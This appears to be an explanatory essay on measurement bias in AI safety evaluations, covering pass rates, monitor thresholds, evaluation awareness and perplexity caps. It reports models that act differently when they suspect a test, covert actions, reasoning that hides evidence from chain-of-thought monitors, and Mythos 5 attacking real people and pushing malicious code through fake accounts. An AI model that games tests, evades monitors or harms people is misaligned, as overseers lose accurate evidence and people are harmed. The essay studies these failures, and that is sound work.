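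This approach requires a numerical threshold, which some developers don't publish. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much measurement bias it would take to change the decision.

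### What a pass rate represents

Two models that both score 0.90 may not be equally safe, even if the grader treats them alike. One might fail by writing offensive jokes and the other by giving instructions for weapons, but a simple pass rate counts these failures equally.

Most safety benchmarks have this limitation. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on their creators' judgment or labels from a language model, or give no reason.

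Pass rates also don't reflect how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and request frequencies from WildChat. The last column below applies their formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
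|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper gives different results for the last two rows, equivalent to 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. These fit the formula only if the two request frequencies are swapped, so the rows are probably mixed up in the paper. Either way, categories with fairly similar refusal rates differ several hundredfold in expected exposure.

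The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. That is an invariance assumption, with testing and deployment as the two groups.

### Comparing versions of one model

A constant bias cancels out when a developer compares two versions of a model, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, but the bias may not be constant if the developer has changed how the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase more to extra refusals and a different way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. The count therefore rose much more than the trait it was meant to measure.

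Human judgments can change between versions too. In a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce teams' submissions without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The difference is evidence that Mythos 5.2 is more useful only if the graders applied the same standard and the teams were similarly skilled.

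One safeguard is to give the new graders the old version's answers, unlabelled and mixed with the new version's. If the old version's score changes, the grading has changed. This requires extra grading, and the developer has to keep the old answers.

### Carrying a monitor to a new model

A shift in a monitor's scores changes how many cases people have to review. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 harmless actions a day. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless actions and 4 for harmful ones. People review any action that scores above a threshold of 3.09. The developer then switches to a new model on which all scores are 0.5 higher, or all are 0.5 lower.

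| | Old model | New model, scores 0.5 higher | New model, scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 100 | 480 | 17 |
| Harmful actions detected | 82% | 92% | 66% |

The upward shift creates extra work for reviewers, but they will notice it on the first day. The downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Alarms fall by about five-sixths even if the new model is just as harmful, which leaves reviewers fewer cases where they might spot the problem. Planting known harmful actions in the monitored data would reveal the drop in detection.

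Resetting the threshold works only if the scores still separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, and newer models may put less of the relevant evidence there. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, reports that in AISI's tests Astra solved, without writing out any steps, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes.

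If a harmful plan leaves less evidence in the reasoning, the monitor's score rises less for the same plan. In a one-factor model, this is a lower loading. A lower threshold would catch more of these plans but also raise more false alarms. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators so that others can follow such changes. This would help most if the indicators' definitions stayed the same across models.

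### Testing and deployment as two groups

Evaluators usually test a model to predict its behavior in deployment. If models behave differently on prompts they identify as likely tests, two models with equal test scores may behave differently in deployment. Models also differ in how often they identify prompts as likely tests, so the same prompts can trigger test-specific behavior in one model but not in another.

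The bias depends on how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behavior:

test rate − deployment rate = (s_test − s_deployment) × (a − u)

Here s is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, a is its rate of misbehavior when it does, and u is its rate when it doesn't. The formula assumes that a and u are the same in testing and deployment.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of cases when they suspect nothing and 10% when they suspect a test. In deployment, neither ever suspects one. In testing, model A suspects it in 90% of cases and model B in 20%, so their rates are

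Model A: 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 20% = 11%

Model B: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 20% = 18%

Model A looks safer by seven points, but both models misbehave in 20% of cases in deployment.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) discusses the broader problem of overseeing AI agents. In 96% of cases in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese report gives the same figure. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, but gives no rate for Argon.

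Anthropic's own measurements allow a comparison. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these shares of test transcripts with high evaluation awareness:

| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures aren't comparable with AISI's 96%. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and counted a transcript only if a judge found that awareness was linked to a concrete choice. That is a much stricter condition than merely considering the possibility of a test.

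A high rate of awareness doesn't prove that the results are biased. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, a equals u and the bias is zero. cheema calls this property *evaluation invariance* and points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior. If suspicion lowered misbehavior by 10 percentage points, the 11-point difference in awareness between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5 would change their comparison by about one point, while a 70-point difference would change it by seven.

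Dropping every run in which a model suspects a test is a poor solution. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only about 20 of 500 would remain, and these would probably come from the scenarios that look least like tests. Comparing runs with and without suspicion can also mislead, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also give the model the strongest incentive to misbehave.

A better method changes the model's suspicion that it is being tested and keeps the scenario the same. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a research digest, describes a study that did this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both long superseded. Removing awareness of the test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both results suggest that awareness made these models behave better,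 though editing the reasoning may have had other effects.

Training can also change awareness of being tested. In the same study, training against scheming raised the share of cases in which o4-mini mentioned being tested, from 0.9% to 5.5%. A before-and-after comparison could therefore overstate how much the training reduced scheming.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on a similar question: whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Changing the models' awareness in both generations, as in the o3 study, could help settle this.

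Bad behavior in a test still counts as evidence, even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a test. In simulated replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of alignment failures.

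### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible yardstick, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

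Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower values mean better predictions. It is usually calculated as e raised to the power of the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given both a probability of 0.25.

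The unit of per-token loss can differ between developers because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character text the same total probability, e⁻³⁰⁰, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.2 and 1.5, and their perplexities are 3.3 and 4.5, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives 0.3 for both.

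Scores also depend on the test data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its models on code they hadn't trained on. A model whose training included more code could do better on this measure without predicting other text better. Anthropic then published its own loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that the two labs' curves can be compared only by shape, because each lab uses its own data and units.

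Different units matter less when comparing one developer's models with each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls this the most useful comparison at first. It still requires a consistent method, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later training stage that teaches models to solve problems, among other things. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models as equal.

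In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) is broadly sympathetic to Pachocki's proposal but doubts that perplexity should be the basis for a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to collaborate on shared measures, but argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's account, however, Pachocki's proposal bases the common limits on loss and other measurements, and labs would agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

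Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly the relationship between perplexity and capability changes across 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. He measured perplexity on text from after all the models' training cutoffs and adjusted it for tokenization. At a fixed perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the overall improvement of 13.3 points a year among the leading open-weight models.

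The intercept drifts with time. A perplexity that corresponds to a capability score of 150 this year would correspond to about 157 next year, so a fixed limit would become less strict. Ivanov infers that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Labs under a cap might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make the drift faster.

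The main result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. This supports the trend, but a strong correlation between data types doesn't rule out that one developer's models have an advantage on all of them.

Making perplexity comparable across labs is fairly practical. An independent evaluator could test each lab's model, as it was before reinforcement learning, on the same new, private texts, calculate the loss per character, and report it separately for code, ordinary prose and other languages. Labs would still have a reason to make their scores look worse to stay under a limit. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

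Making perplexity a fair measure of *capability* is harder, because models with equal perplexity would also need to be about equally capable after all their training. An evaluator could check this by testing finished models from several labs on the same tasks and estimating a separate offset for each lab. If the offsets were large or changed quickly, the limit would also have to use the finished models' capabilities.

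### Remedies and their costs

Recalibrating a monitor for each model and domain is the most direct remedy, but it requires a lot of data. Estimating a false-positive rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 independent harmless cases. Recalibrating for five models in eight domains would therefore require 40 thresholds and about 18,000 cases. Recalibration can also lower detection, as it did for the jailbreak probes. Person-fit statistics could help evaluators choose which models to check first, though they miss biases that affect every item.

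Evaluators can remove items with differential item functioning (DIF) or give them separate parameters for each family. Removing items keeps the score simple but narrows the test. For example, the HarmBench audit flagged two cybercrime items even under its narrowest matching, and deleting them would reduce the test's coverage of cybercrime. Separate parameters keep the items but make the score harder to explain, and both options depend on other items being fair.

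Reporting a separate score for each trait avoids adding up scores that measure different things. The HarmBench audit supports at least a separate score for copyright. Each score is less precise, though, because it uses fewer items. With a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for a 400-item test but 3 points for each of four 100-item sections. Separate scores also don't give a single ranking unless someone decides how much each trait counts.

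Some traits need a different kind of score, because both too much and too little can cause failure. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the chance of success is highest when a model's tendency falls within an "ideal band". In one example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one would both choose badly. They could get the same total score but need opposite corrections. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capabilities and tendencies together predicted behavior better than either alone. Their method requires evaluators to judge the ideal band for each item, and the paper used a language model to do this.

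The easiest remedy is to state how large an offset would change the conclusion. If the pass mark is 0.90 and the grading error is at most 0.03, a model that scored 0.95 would pass even after correcting for the error, but one that scored 0.92 might not. Estimating the plausible offset still requires some labeling, and evaluators have to accept that some comparisons will have no clear answer. They should also choose the range of plausible offsets before they see the scores, since a developer whose model has narrowly passed has a reason to prefer a small one.
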